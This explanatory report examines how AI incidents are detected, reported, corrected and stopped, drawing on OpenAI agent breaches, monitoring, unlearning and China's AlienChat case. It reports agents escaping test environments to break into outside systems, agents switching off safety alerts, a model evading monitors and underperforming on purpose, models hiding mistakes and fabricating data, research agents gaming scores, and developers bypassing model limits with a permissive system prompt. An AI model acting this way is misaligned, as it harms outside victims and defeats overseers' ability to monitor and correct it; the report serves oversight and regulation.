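About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a random 1% sample of all agents' transcripts would have had about a 99.9% chance of including at least one of theirs. In June, a single agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and a 1% sample would have had only a 1% chance of including its transcript. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, however serious. Reviewing the sampled transcripts can also be slow. The Hugging Face transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

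Alerts are faster because a program watches activity as it happens and notifies staff when it detects a suspicious pattern, such as an account requesting unusual permissions. But the program catches only the kinds of behaviour its designers prepared it for, and too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore it. The alerts that OpenAI's staff received in June and July came from ordinary security monitoring, which detected odd activity on the company's network but didn't reveal what the agents were trying to achieve.

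A monitor that reads an agent's whole sequence of actions can catch harm that isn't visible in any single step, such as when the insurer's agent opens a medical file and then emails a repair firm. In one mode of OpenAI's coding tool, a second model checks each action that needs special permission before it runs, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. When OpenAI tested this on records of the July attack, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions. But actions don't always reveal their purpose, since an agent that opens 50 files could be looking for a missing invoice or a password.

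Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this "chain of thought" can help distinguish these cases. During the July attack, one agent wrote in its reasoning that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". But an operator that rents its model may not have access to the full reasoning. Even the outside investigators could publish only 30 verbatim excerpts, because OpenAI treats the reasoning as intellectual property.

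### Privacy and deleted records

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so stored conversations that help an operator find faults can also expose users if they leak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for the purpose it is using them for. Business customers may also want their supplier to delete conversations quickly. China's requirement to keep network logs for six months doesn't prevent quick deletion, because those logs needn't include conversations.

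Deleting records early limits how far back a company can search. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of old test and training records, and had documented it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, it would have had nothing to search.

OpenAI could keep and search these records freely because they came from its own research and not from customers. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than $500,000 a day. A small operator couldn't afford this, and a large one that searched a year of its customers' conversations would raise privacy problems that OpenAI's review largely avoided.

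An operator can reduce the conflict by checking each conversation automatically and keeping only those its monitor flags. Its staff then see far fewer private conversations. But if the monitor misses something, a later search can't find it, and only a later search found the Medicare breach.

### Signs that OpenAI's staff saw before July

The Hugging Face attack began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests, and its agents escaped their restricted environment. They entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, as Dubach recounts on his blog. It announced the attack three days later without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

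On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network prompted an investigation. On 20 July, nine days after the agents got in, the investigators connected that activity with the attack on Hugging Face.

However, OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. An alert on 27 June led responders to one of the hacking tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired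 it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled that incident didn't understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, and the chronology supports this. More detailed logs probably wouldn't have made much difference, because staff had already noticed the behaviour. They needed to connect the separate signs, and they needed someone with the authority to stop the tests.

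OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An hour's delay is much better than nine days, but agents can still do a lot in an hour. Dubach's total of 17,613 recorded actions in the Hugging Face case works out at very roughly 150 to 190 an hour between 9 and 13 July.

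OpenAI also claims that its current monitors, which read agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It was already using such monitors elsewhere but didn't run them on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors for its review with the hindsight of this incident. If the current monitors include those improvements, their success on this incident is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they didn't act on the alert on 27 June.

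### How long detection took

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got around blocks on Medicare's statistics portal and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

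OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for security tips. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government was therefore responsible for part of the delay, and OpenAI was responsible for the 84 days before the email.

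Delays varied in other cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May. OpenAI reacted much faster to a later hack affecting the New South Wales government, which Kwon said it reported within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon credited the faster response to live monitoring, which sets off an alarm when a model in a test misuses the internet.

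| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | OpenAI, in a later review |
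| Anthropic models break into outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Unclear; Anthropic announced it |
| Incident in a Google test | May | By September | September | Unclear; Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI agent hacks a New South Wales government system | Shortly before 6 October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | OpenAI, through live monitoring |

The delays in the Anthropic and Google rows are upper limits on how long detection took, since either company may have known of its case before speaking publicly. The Medicare and New South Wales cases suggest that live monitoring can cut detection time from months to days, but the New South Wales figure comes from the company and covers only one case.

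Live monitoring can fail. In October, OpenAI's agents weakened or switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. An operator can guard against such failures by having a separate system check that the monitor is still working, provided the agent can't access that system too.

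### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Reading a model's reasoning has helped OpenAI catch and reduce misbehaviour, but the method works only if the model writes down what matters. In 2025, researchers including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. A model may reach a decision without writing down the real reason, or write an innocent explanation for a harmful action.

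OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's system card calls the overall decline in monitorability "substantial".

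These results show what Astra can do when a tester tells it to hide things, but not that it hides things in ordinary use. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in text that looks unrelated. Even so, because of these results, a monitor's finding that nothing is wrong in a model's reasoning deserves less confidence for Astra than for Sol.

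OpenAI now monitors for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and it applies similar monitoring internally. These monitors can read actions as well as reasoning, so they can still catch an agent that deletes a database while its reasoning gives an innocent explanation. They are less useful against harmful omissions, such as failing to mention a known security hole. OpenAI says auditors need methods that don't depend on written reasoning. Auditors could, for example, examine a model's internal computations.

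The decline could also spread to other companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped" transformers, a design that reuses parts of the network and lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several outside experts worried less about Astra than about other developers adopting and extending the design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Without one, a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may fall behind competitors that don't.

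### What the incidents leave out

Most of the known cases happened in tests or training, often with fewer safeguards than the services customers use. In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and the software around the model could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same kind of hacking test. That is a good reason not to treat the summer's failures as typical of the services customers use. Many review laws, including China's Interim Measures, also don't cover internal tests.

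A developer also has advantages in a test that it may lack in a live service. It chooses the task, can keep every record and can stop the run without cutting off a customer. If a developer still takes weeks to discover a break-in during a test, an operator with only its own logs may take at least as long.

Developers can count only the incidents they detect. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. That number depends on how thoroughly the company searched as well as on how often its agents misbehaved. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases like OpenAI's, which is reassuring only to the extent that its search could have recognised such a case.

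A company can estimate how much it misses by searching the same records in two independent ways. Suppose an automatic monitor finds 60 incidents, a separate review finds 40, and 30 appear in both. The review has confirmed half of the monitor's 60, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which gives an estimated total of:

60 × 40 / 30 = 80

The two searches found 70 different incidents out of an estimated 80, so about ten remain undetected. But this estimate is too low if both methods miss the same kind of incident, such as harm that an agent causes slowly over several months. Those cases don't affect the overlap between the two searches, so the calculation leaves them out.

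### What "promptly" means when discovery is late

Reporting duties usually begin when a company discovers an incident. The Medicare delay has two parts:

84 days = 55 days until OpenAI had documented the breach + 29 days until it told Australia

A reporting deadline can shorten only the second part of the delay. If OpenAI had written to the agency on 12 August, Australia would still have learned of the breach 55 days late. OpenAI attributed the other 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

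OpenAI would have missed both a 15-day reporting deadline like California's (27 August) and a 72-hour deadline like New York's (15 August). This comparison of speed doesn't show that OpenAI broke either law. California's deadline covers reports to the state about critical safety incidents, which may not include this breach, and New York's law applies only from 2027.

The date of discovery can also be hard to determine. In the Hugging Face case, a regulator could choose late May, when staff first saw the agents' unauthorised activity, or 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of making that connection, but a 15-day deadline counted from late May would have passed a month before the attack began. The earlier date makes sense if the law requires companies to report dangerous behaviour by a model. It makes less sense if the law covers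 only harm to outsiders, because the attack hadn't happened yet.

Companies may also disagree about whether an event is reportable. OpenAI treated an incident involving a wiki as misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, and the company's leaders reportedly knew of it for weeks before it became public. OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* questions this because OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. Still, a code for serious incidents may leave it unclear whether companies should report less serious ones.

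*"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published rules for its own disclosures, together with six cases that included models hiding mistakes and making up data. The Medicare breach wasn't among them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There is a good argument for delaying publication, since announcing an unfixed weakness could help attackers. But this doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim privately, because the victim needs the information to fix the weakness.

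The law could set one deadline for a first notice and a later one for the explanation. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months but proposes narrower initial inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. In the Medicare case, a first notice needed little more than the portal's name, the date and what the agent had accessed. Kwon now agrees that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

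A deadline that runs from discovery also favours companies that don't look for incidents, a weakness shared by Article 14 of China's Interim Measures. A regulator could instead start the deadline when a competent operator should have noticed the incident, but it would need evidence of how quickly that is possible. Staging harmless imitations of an incident and timing the response is one way to get it. If an operator's monitors detect the imitations within an hour but its staff take three weeks to act, the operator can't blame the delay on the difficulty of seeing what its model does.

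For an ordinary chatbot, a reasonable meaning of "promptly" depends on how the provider learns of the fault. An output filter can detect a banned slogan within seconds, and the provider can set it to block the answer immediately. If a user complains that the chatbot has falsely accused a pharmacist of fraud, staff may need a day or two to check the court records. Until then, the provider doesn't know whether the answer was unlawful.

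## Whether unlawful behaviour can be corrected or stopped once it is found

Suppose the court records show that no court ever convicted the pharmacist of fraud. The provider now knows that its chatbot made a false accusation. Article 14 of China's Interim Measures requires the provider to stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation and to correct the fault. Remedies range from writing a filter rule, which takes a minute, to training a new model, which takes months. The table lists them roughly from quickest and shallowest to slowest and deepest, with withdrawal last because it removes the service instead of repairing it.

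| Remedy | Rough time | Main cost | How the fault can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a phrase | Minutes | Lawful answers that use the same words | The model words it differently |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes, plus testing | Staff time | The model ignores the instruction, or someone removes it |
| Train the model further | Hours to days, plus testing | Computing power, examples, possible damage to other abilities | Through untrained variations or later training |
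| Make the model unlearn something | Hours to days, plus testing | The same, plus loss of related knowledge | Through follow-up questions or later training |
| Retrain from scratch on filtered data | Weeks to months | Most of the cost of the original training | Through documents the filter missed, or web searches |
| Withdraw the service | Minutes to hours | Every lawful use of the service | Through copies or similar services elsewhere |

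### Blocking a phrase or changing the instructions

If a model falsely says that a pharmacist committed fraud, the developer can block every answer containing both the pharmacist's name and the word "fraud". This rule takes effect immediately and costs almost nothing. But it lets through the claim that the pharmacist "served time for faking prescriptions", and it blocks the true statement that the pharmacist has never faced a fraud charge.

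A new line in the system prompt, such as "never accuse private individuals of crimes", covers more wordings. Clear instructions can help a great deal, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, but the model may still fail to follow them.

Neither remedy changes the weights, so the model is as likely as before to produce the accusation if someone removes the rule.

### Training the fault away

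Further training changes the model itself. The developer collects prompts that trigger the fault, pairs them with better answers and trains the model on the pairs. The training may take less than an hour on a small model. Finding a method that works takes longer, because someone has to think of it, try it and check for side effects.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. It covered ten faults, including deception, social bias, leaking personal information and claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open-weight model. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five public tests, without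 seeing the test questions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model gives acceptable answers 60% of the time and training raises this to 70%, the training has closed 25% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across the tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

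The agents reduced all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents hadn't known about, and the gains held in models up to 4.7 times as large. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost $960, at roughly $4 an hour per agent, not counting the chips. For seven of the faults, the researchers had collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, though the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

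In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

These results weaken the argument that correcting a model is too slow or expensive to be a legal duty, but they don't show that training removes a fault. In comparison runs on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The study also covered faults that good public tests already measure, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive later training for other tasks.

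When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. A provider that responds to a complaint by training its model only on the reported question about the pharmacist will probably fix that question and little else. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A provider under pressure to show a successful correction could be tempted to do the same.

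### Making a model forget

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from the weights. One simple method, gradient difference, minimises

L = L_keep − λ × L_forget

L_keep is the model's error on material it should keep, L_forget is its error on material it should forget, and λ sets how strongly training pushes it to forget. The knowledge remains if λ is too low, and the model gets worse at everything if λ is too high.

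Tests can overstate how much a model has unlearned. A model may fail to pick the right answer from a list but still write it in reply to an open question, so *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends also checking the text a model generates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that models could often recover apparently forgotten facts when a user asked them to correct themselves or built on earlier dialogue. Stronger unlearning reduced this recovery, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid instead of erasing the knowledge.

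More training can also undo the removal. In an experiment in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an unlearned model regained the removed knowledge within 50 training steps, while a model trained on data that had been strictly filtered from the start needed 350 steps to learn it. A likely reason is that training after the fact leaves most of a model's abilities in place and adds a thin "wrapper" that hides some of them, as Jain and colleagues argued in 2023. Developers keep training their models, so an ordinary update could disturb the wrapper even if nobody attacks the model.

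The effects of some recent unlearning methods last longer. After the treatment in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model answered 3% of the forgotten questions correctly, both before and after further training on unrelated material. A harder attack of 1,000 steps raised the figure to 15% on topics the attack hadn't covered. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers an explanation based on 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting that left the model's other abilities undisturbed survived an attack, but forgetting that came after even a 0.1% disturbance could usually be reversed. These results suggest that unlearning can last, but a provider would have to test its own model before claiming that it does.

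Unlearning is also the wrong remedy for the pharmacist. The model may have fabricated the conviction, in which case there is no training document to unlearn. Removing all information about the pharmacist could make false claims more likely, since models tend to fabricate details about people who appear rarely in their training data.

### Starting again with cleaner data

The most thorough fix is to train a new model on data that never contained the unwanted material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to exclude knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents, and in the milder version of the filter, a classifier then reviewed some of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

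The filtered models performed much worse on the dangerous topics and no worse on others. They also resisted training on the dangerous material for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Those tokens amount to only about 0.05% of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 10,000 steps could run more. They think obtaining good material would be harder for the attacker, since the harmless substitute they used had cost its creators over $200,000 to prepare, including the tests.

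Filtering can be more precise than deleting whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data. Their largest models then needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount about medicine, and their other abilities suffered less than when whole documents were removed.

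However, filtering training data is a slow way to correct a fault after release. The filtering took O'Brien and colleagues about a day and a half on 80 chips, but a company with a finished model then has to repeat the whole training run, which takes weeks or months for a large model. In the meantime, the old model either stays in use with temporary safeguards or goes offline.

Filtering also works much better for some kinds of unlawful content than for others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns a fact about a virus from a few documents, whereas a tendency to insult people doesn't depend on precise knowledge. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, possibly because a model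 has to recognise such text to avoid it. This evidence gives little assurance that the data filtering in China's recommended standard will permanently stop insults or extremist slogans.

Filtering also doesn't help once someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models could use dangerous material that the researchers placed in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search could find and repeat what its developer had removed.

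### What Article 14 can demand

Article 14 gives "model optimization training" as an example of a correction. Further training fits this phrase best, and unlearning probably fits too. If good tests can measure a fault, a developer with its own model weights may be able to make the correction in days, well within the three months that the abandoned draft allowed. But a fault can return after any of these kinds of training, so no developer can safely promise that it never will.

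Training alone is also a poor way to meet the demand to act promptly, because the model keeps giving unlawful answers while the developer retrains it. The sensible order is to block the known wording at once, then train the model on many variations of the fault, and keep the block until tests show that it's no longer needed. An operator that rents its model can block the wording itself but has to ask its supplier to do the training.

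A provider's statement that it retrained the model doesn't show that the correction worked, so a regulator could ask for failure rates before and after the training, measured on questions the provider didn't train on. If the chatbot accused innocent people in 40 of 100 such questions before and 2 of 100 after, the training clearly helped. If a fault occurs once in 50,000 answers, the provider needs about 150,000 answers without the fault to show, by the 3/n rule, that the rate has fallen at all. For faults that rare, a regulator will often have to judge the corrective measures themselves rather than their results.

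The 2026 rules on AI companions also require providers to act before a fault appears. According to Latham & Watkins, providers that train models for these services must routinely inspect their training data and keep optimising and updating it.

### When anyone can download the model

All these remedies depend on somebody controlling the copy in use. A developer that has released a model's weights can publish a repaired version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the repair reaches users only if other companies choose to adopt it. Staff of Z.AI, which releases leading open-weight models, helped write the framework, so this admission goes against the company's interest.

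Other people can also undo safeguards. Further training with a few dozen examples can remove them within minutes, according to UK AI Security Institute findings cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Training on harmless data can weaken them by accident, so a shop that trains an open-weight model on its product catalogue should retest it. Whoever runs the model can also remove labels that mark text or images as AI-generated.

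*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses this evidence to argue against restricting open weights. Closed models that customers can train through an API have the same weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. That is a good reason to regulate access to training as well as access to weights. But OpenAI can then inspect the training examples, delete the altered model and close the account, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this.

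How much the difference matters depends on how capable the open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Other estimates are somewhat longer:

- Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
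- The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten for most of 2025, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the figure in his title for Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The estimates use different tests, but all suggest that within three to seven months, an ability a company can switch off today will be available in a form nobody can switch off. But few people could run the best of these models at home. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most users therefore reach such a model through a hosting company, which can block requests, suspend customers and take the model down.

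The law can still require each party to act on what it controls. Before release, the developer can filter its data and test versions of the model altered as an attacker might alter them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes such testing as necessary for judging the worst case. After release, the developer can warn users and publish fixes. A company that offers a chatbot built on the model can meet every part of Article 14 for its own copy, and hosting companies can cut off their customers. A person who runs an altered copy on a private computer is still subject to criminal and civil law, but no provider can correct that copy.

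### Who can order a stop

When a repair fails or takes too long, the remaining option is to stop the system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compared 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding rules on stopping in only seven, which come from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only three of these provide for halting a running system. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it.

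The laws also differ in who may stop a system. The EU's AI Act calls for a "stop" button on high-risk systems, which the companies and people using them may press but public authorities may not. South Korean agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or limb. Vietnam's law makes developers and providers responsible for suspending or recalling a system after a serious incident, and the state can also order them to do so. In China, the authorities can suspend a chatbot service whose provider refuses to correct it. Perez concludes that the Chinese rules exist to control information and don't deal with interrupting a running model.

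That gap hardly matters for an ordinary chatbot, because suspending the service stops the answers. It matters much more for an agent, because parts of its work may be running in different places. If an insurer stops the model behind its claims agent, an email the agent has already queued may still go out. If the insurer cuts off the email account, the agent may try another channel. Perez identifies six points at which someone could intervene, including the model, its tools, the servers and the power supply, and different companies often control them. He found no law that coordinates a stop at several of these points among those he examined. Stopping the agent also does not reverse payments that have already gone through.

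Perez also studied 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI. Two language models from rival companies classified each case, and he resolved their disagreements under rules he had set beforehand. In about 80% of the incidents, nothing interrupted the system. The system was stopped in 241 incidents, only 32 of them by a technical cut-off built into it and most of the rest by companies, regulators and courts.

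Perez judged that 632 of the incidents without a stop could have had one, but that 506 lacked the legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. This suggests that the means of control often exist without the legal authority to use them. The finding is weakest for unlawful content, because his rules counted deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as legal gaps, even though he acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such material in advance. For agents, the missing element was technical in 86% of cases. The database is also a list of things that went wrong, so it probably leaves out many systems that someone stopped in time.

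A company can quickly stop a model that only it holds. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after the company had trained a classifier to block the trick that had prompted the order. The withdrawal gave Anthropic time to prepare a narrower remedy, but it also cut off people with no connection to the problem for almost three weeks. Perez notes that laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about when and how a system may start again.

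A regulator can go further and order a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Compliance is hard to prove because weights are easy to copy, and the order relied on the company's sworn statement. If the weights were already public, deleting the company's own copy would achieve very little.

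### The companions that disappeared

In July 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies shut down AI companion services on a large scale to comply with China's rules on human-like services, according to the Associated Press report *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026). Some of the services' characters were romantic partners, and others imitated relatives who had died.

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and says she never got to say goodbye. Other users deleted the apps in protest or urged one another to complain to the authorities. Song Wenxin, who wasn't strongly attached to any AI companion, told Fu that AI had supported her when she moved to a new city for her first job and had no friends her own age there.

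The rules ban virtual partners outright only for minors. Providers can still offer them to adults if they carry out the required assessments and avoid encouraging dependence, so companies that closed their services to adults went further than the ban required. A likely reason is that a provider can hardly prove that a companion designed to be affectionate will never make someone dependent on it. The regulation's fines are small for companies of this size, but the authorities can also order a service to close. A provider that shuts down its own service removes the legal risk, which filters and further training only reduce.

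For the user, however, a companion's character is the service. If an insurer replaces its chatbot, customers can still ask about burst geysers. ByteDance directed users to another of its apps for creating characters, and Li said it wasn't the same.

Withdrawal doesn't necessarily end the behaviour either. Some users uploaded their old chats to other apps to recreate their companions. Someone with an open-weight model and enough computing power could do the same at home, without the checks for distress that the rules require of providers.

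The law can reduce the disruption to users when a service is stopped and still keep the power to stop it. The Chinese rules require providers to announce a closure in advance where possible and to let users copy their chat histories. They don't appear to set a minimum notice period. Several weeks' notice would make sense when the danger is dependence that develops over months, but not when a chatbot is encouraging suicide.

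A stop can also be limited to individual users. Under a California bill that didn't pass, a companion chatbot would have been paused for a user after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. A provider can do this only if it can tell which users are in danger, which it doesn't need to know to close the whole service.

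## How courts and regulators have separated inability from choice

The AI companion app AlienChat closed in April 2024 because police arrested its two developers after a user reported it. They became the first people in China sentenced to prison over sexual content that an AI service generated for its users. They argued in part that they hadn't caused the app to generate it, so the courts had to decide whether they had been unable to prevent unlawful output or had chosen to allow it.

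### What AlienChat's developers did

The developers created the app in May 2023 and launched it a month later. They connected it to overseas language models without a security assessment or registration, as Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*. Users could invent a character or choose one that someone else had published, then chat with it privately. By the time of the arrests, 116,000 people had registered and 24,000 had paid a total of about 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000).

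The models came with limits on sexual content, but the developers wrote system prompts to get around them, including the phrase "explicit sexual content is allowed". They ranked the most popular characters and rewarded their creators. They also advertised that the app could talk about sex, according to 廖 (2026), in *陸網友「與AI聊色」！開發者涉「製猥褻物品牟利罪」被判刑4年*. They reviewed the characters' background stories but didn't properly check what users typed or how the app replied.

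Police assessors examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 randomly chosen paying users. They judged 3,618 segments (29%) obscene, and 141 users had at least one obscene segment in their chats. The share for the whole app may have been lower, because people who wanted sexual chats were probably more likely to pay.

In September 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui District People's Court sentenced the two developers of an AI companion chat app to four years and 18 months in prison. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判* (2026), the court found that they had designed and "optimised" the app to keep producing obscene content, and that its output was highly controllable and predictable.

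The developers could expect the app to write a lot of sexual text because their prompts allowed it, but "predictable" can't mean that they knew which sentence would come next. The prompts are better evidence of what they could expect than the police sample, which only shows how often the app wrote such text.

The developers presumably could not retrain the foreign models, but they didn't need to, because the fault lay largely in the system prompt, which an operator controls even when it rents the model. The court's finding of control therefore has little bearing on an operator that leaves a model's limits in place and finds that they sometimes fail.

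### Whether the prompts caused the output

On appeal, the developers claimed they had changed the prompts to make the characters livelier and more emotional. There was also testimony that users had steered the chats towards sex. Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, asked the court to hear AI experts and order experiments on whether the same prompts would necessarily produce pornography.

They probably wouldn't, because a model samples its words. But this standard is too demanding, since if a prompt had to make an output certain in order to cause it, hardly any operator would cause what its chatbot writes.

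A better experiment would measure how much the developers' prompts raised the rate of obscene answers. Testers could send the same messages to the same model, once with AlienChat's system prompt and once with a neutral one, and repeat each conversation many times. They would also need to vary the messages. The results might look like these invented figures for the share of obscene answers:

| | Ordinary messages | Messages that ask for sexual content |
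|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 0% | 3% |
| System prompt that permits sexual content | 1% | 60% |

Among users who ask for sexual content, the operator's prompt raises the rate from 3% to 60%. The share of those obscene answers that would not have appeared without it is:

(60 − 3) / 60 = 95%

The users' messages matter just as much in this example, because ordinary messages produce almost no obscene output. Both sides would therefore be right about the cause. The court would still have to decide whether an operator is responsible for a result that also depended on the user, and an operator that advertises sexual chat can hardly claim that requests for obscene content were unexpected.

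The experiment could also help the defence. If the neutral prompt produced obscene answers 55% of the time, the developers' wording would have made little difference. They would then be at fault mainly for choosing that model and not checking its answers.

The police sample can't be used to settle this question because it contains no chats with a neutral prompt. It does suggest that the amount of obscene text depended partly on the user. The 150 users averaged 83 segments each, and if every segment had an independent 29% chance of being obscene, almost no user with 83 segments would have had none that were obscene. Nine users had none, though some of them may have chatted very little.

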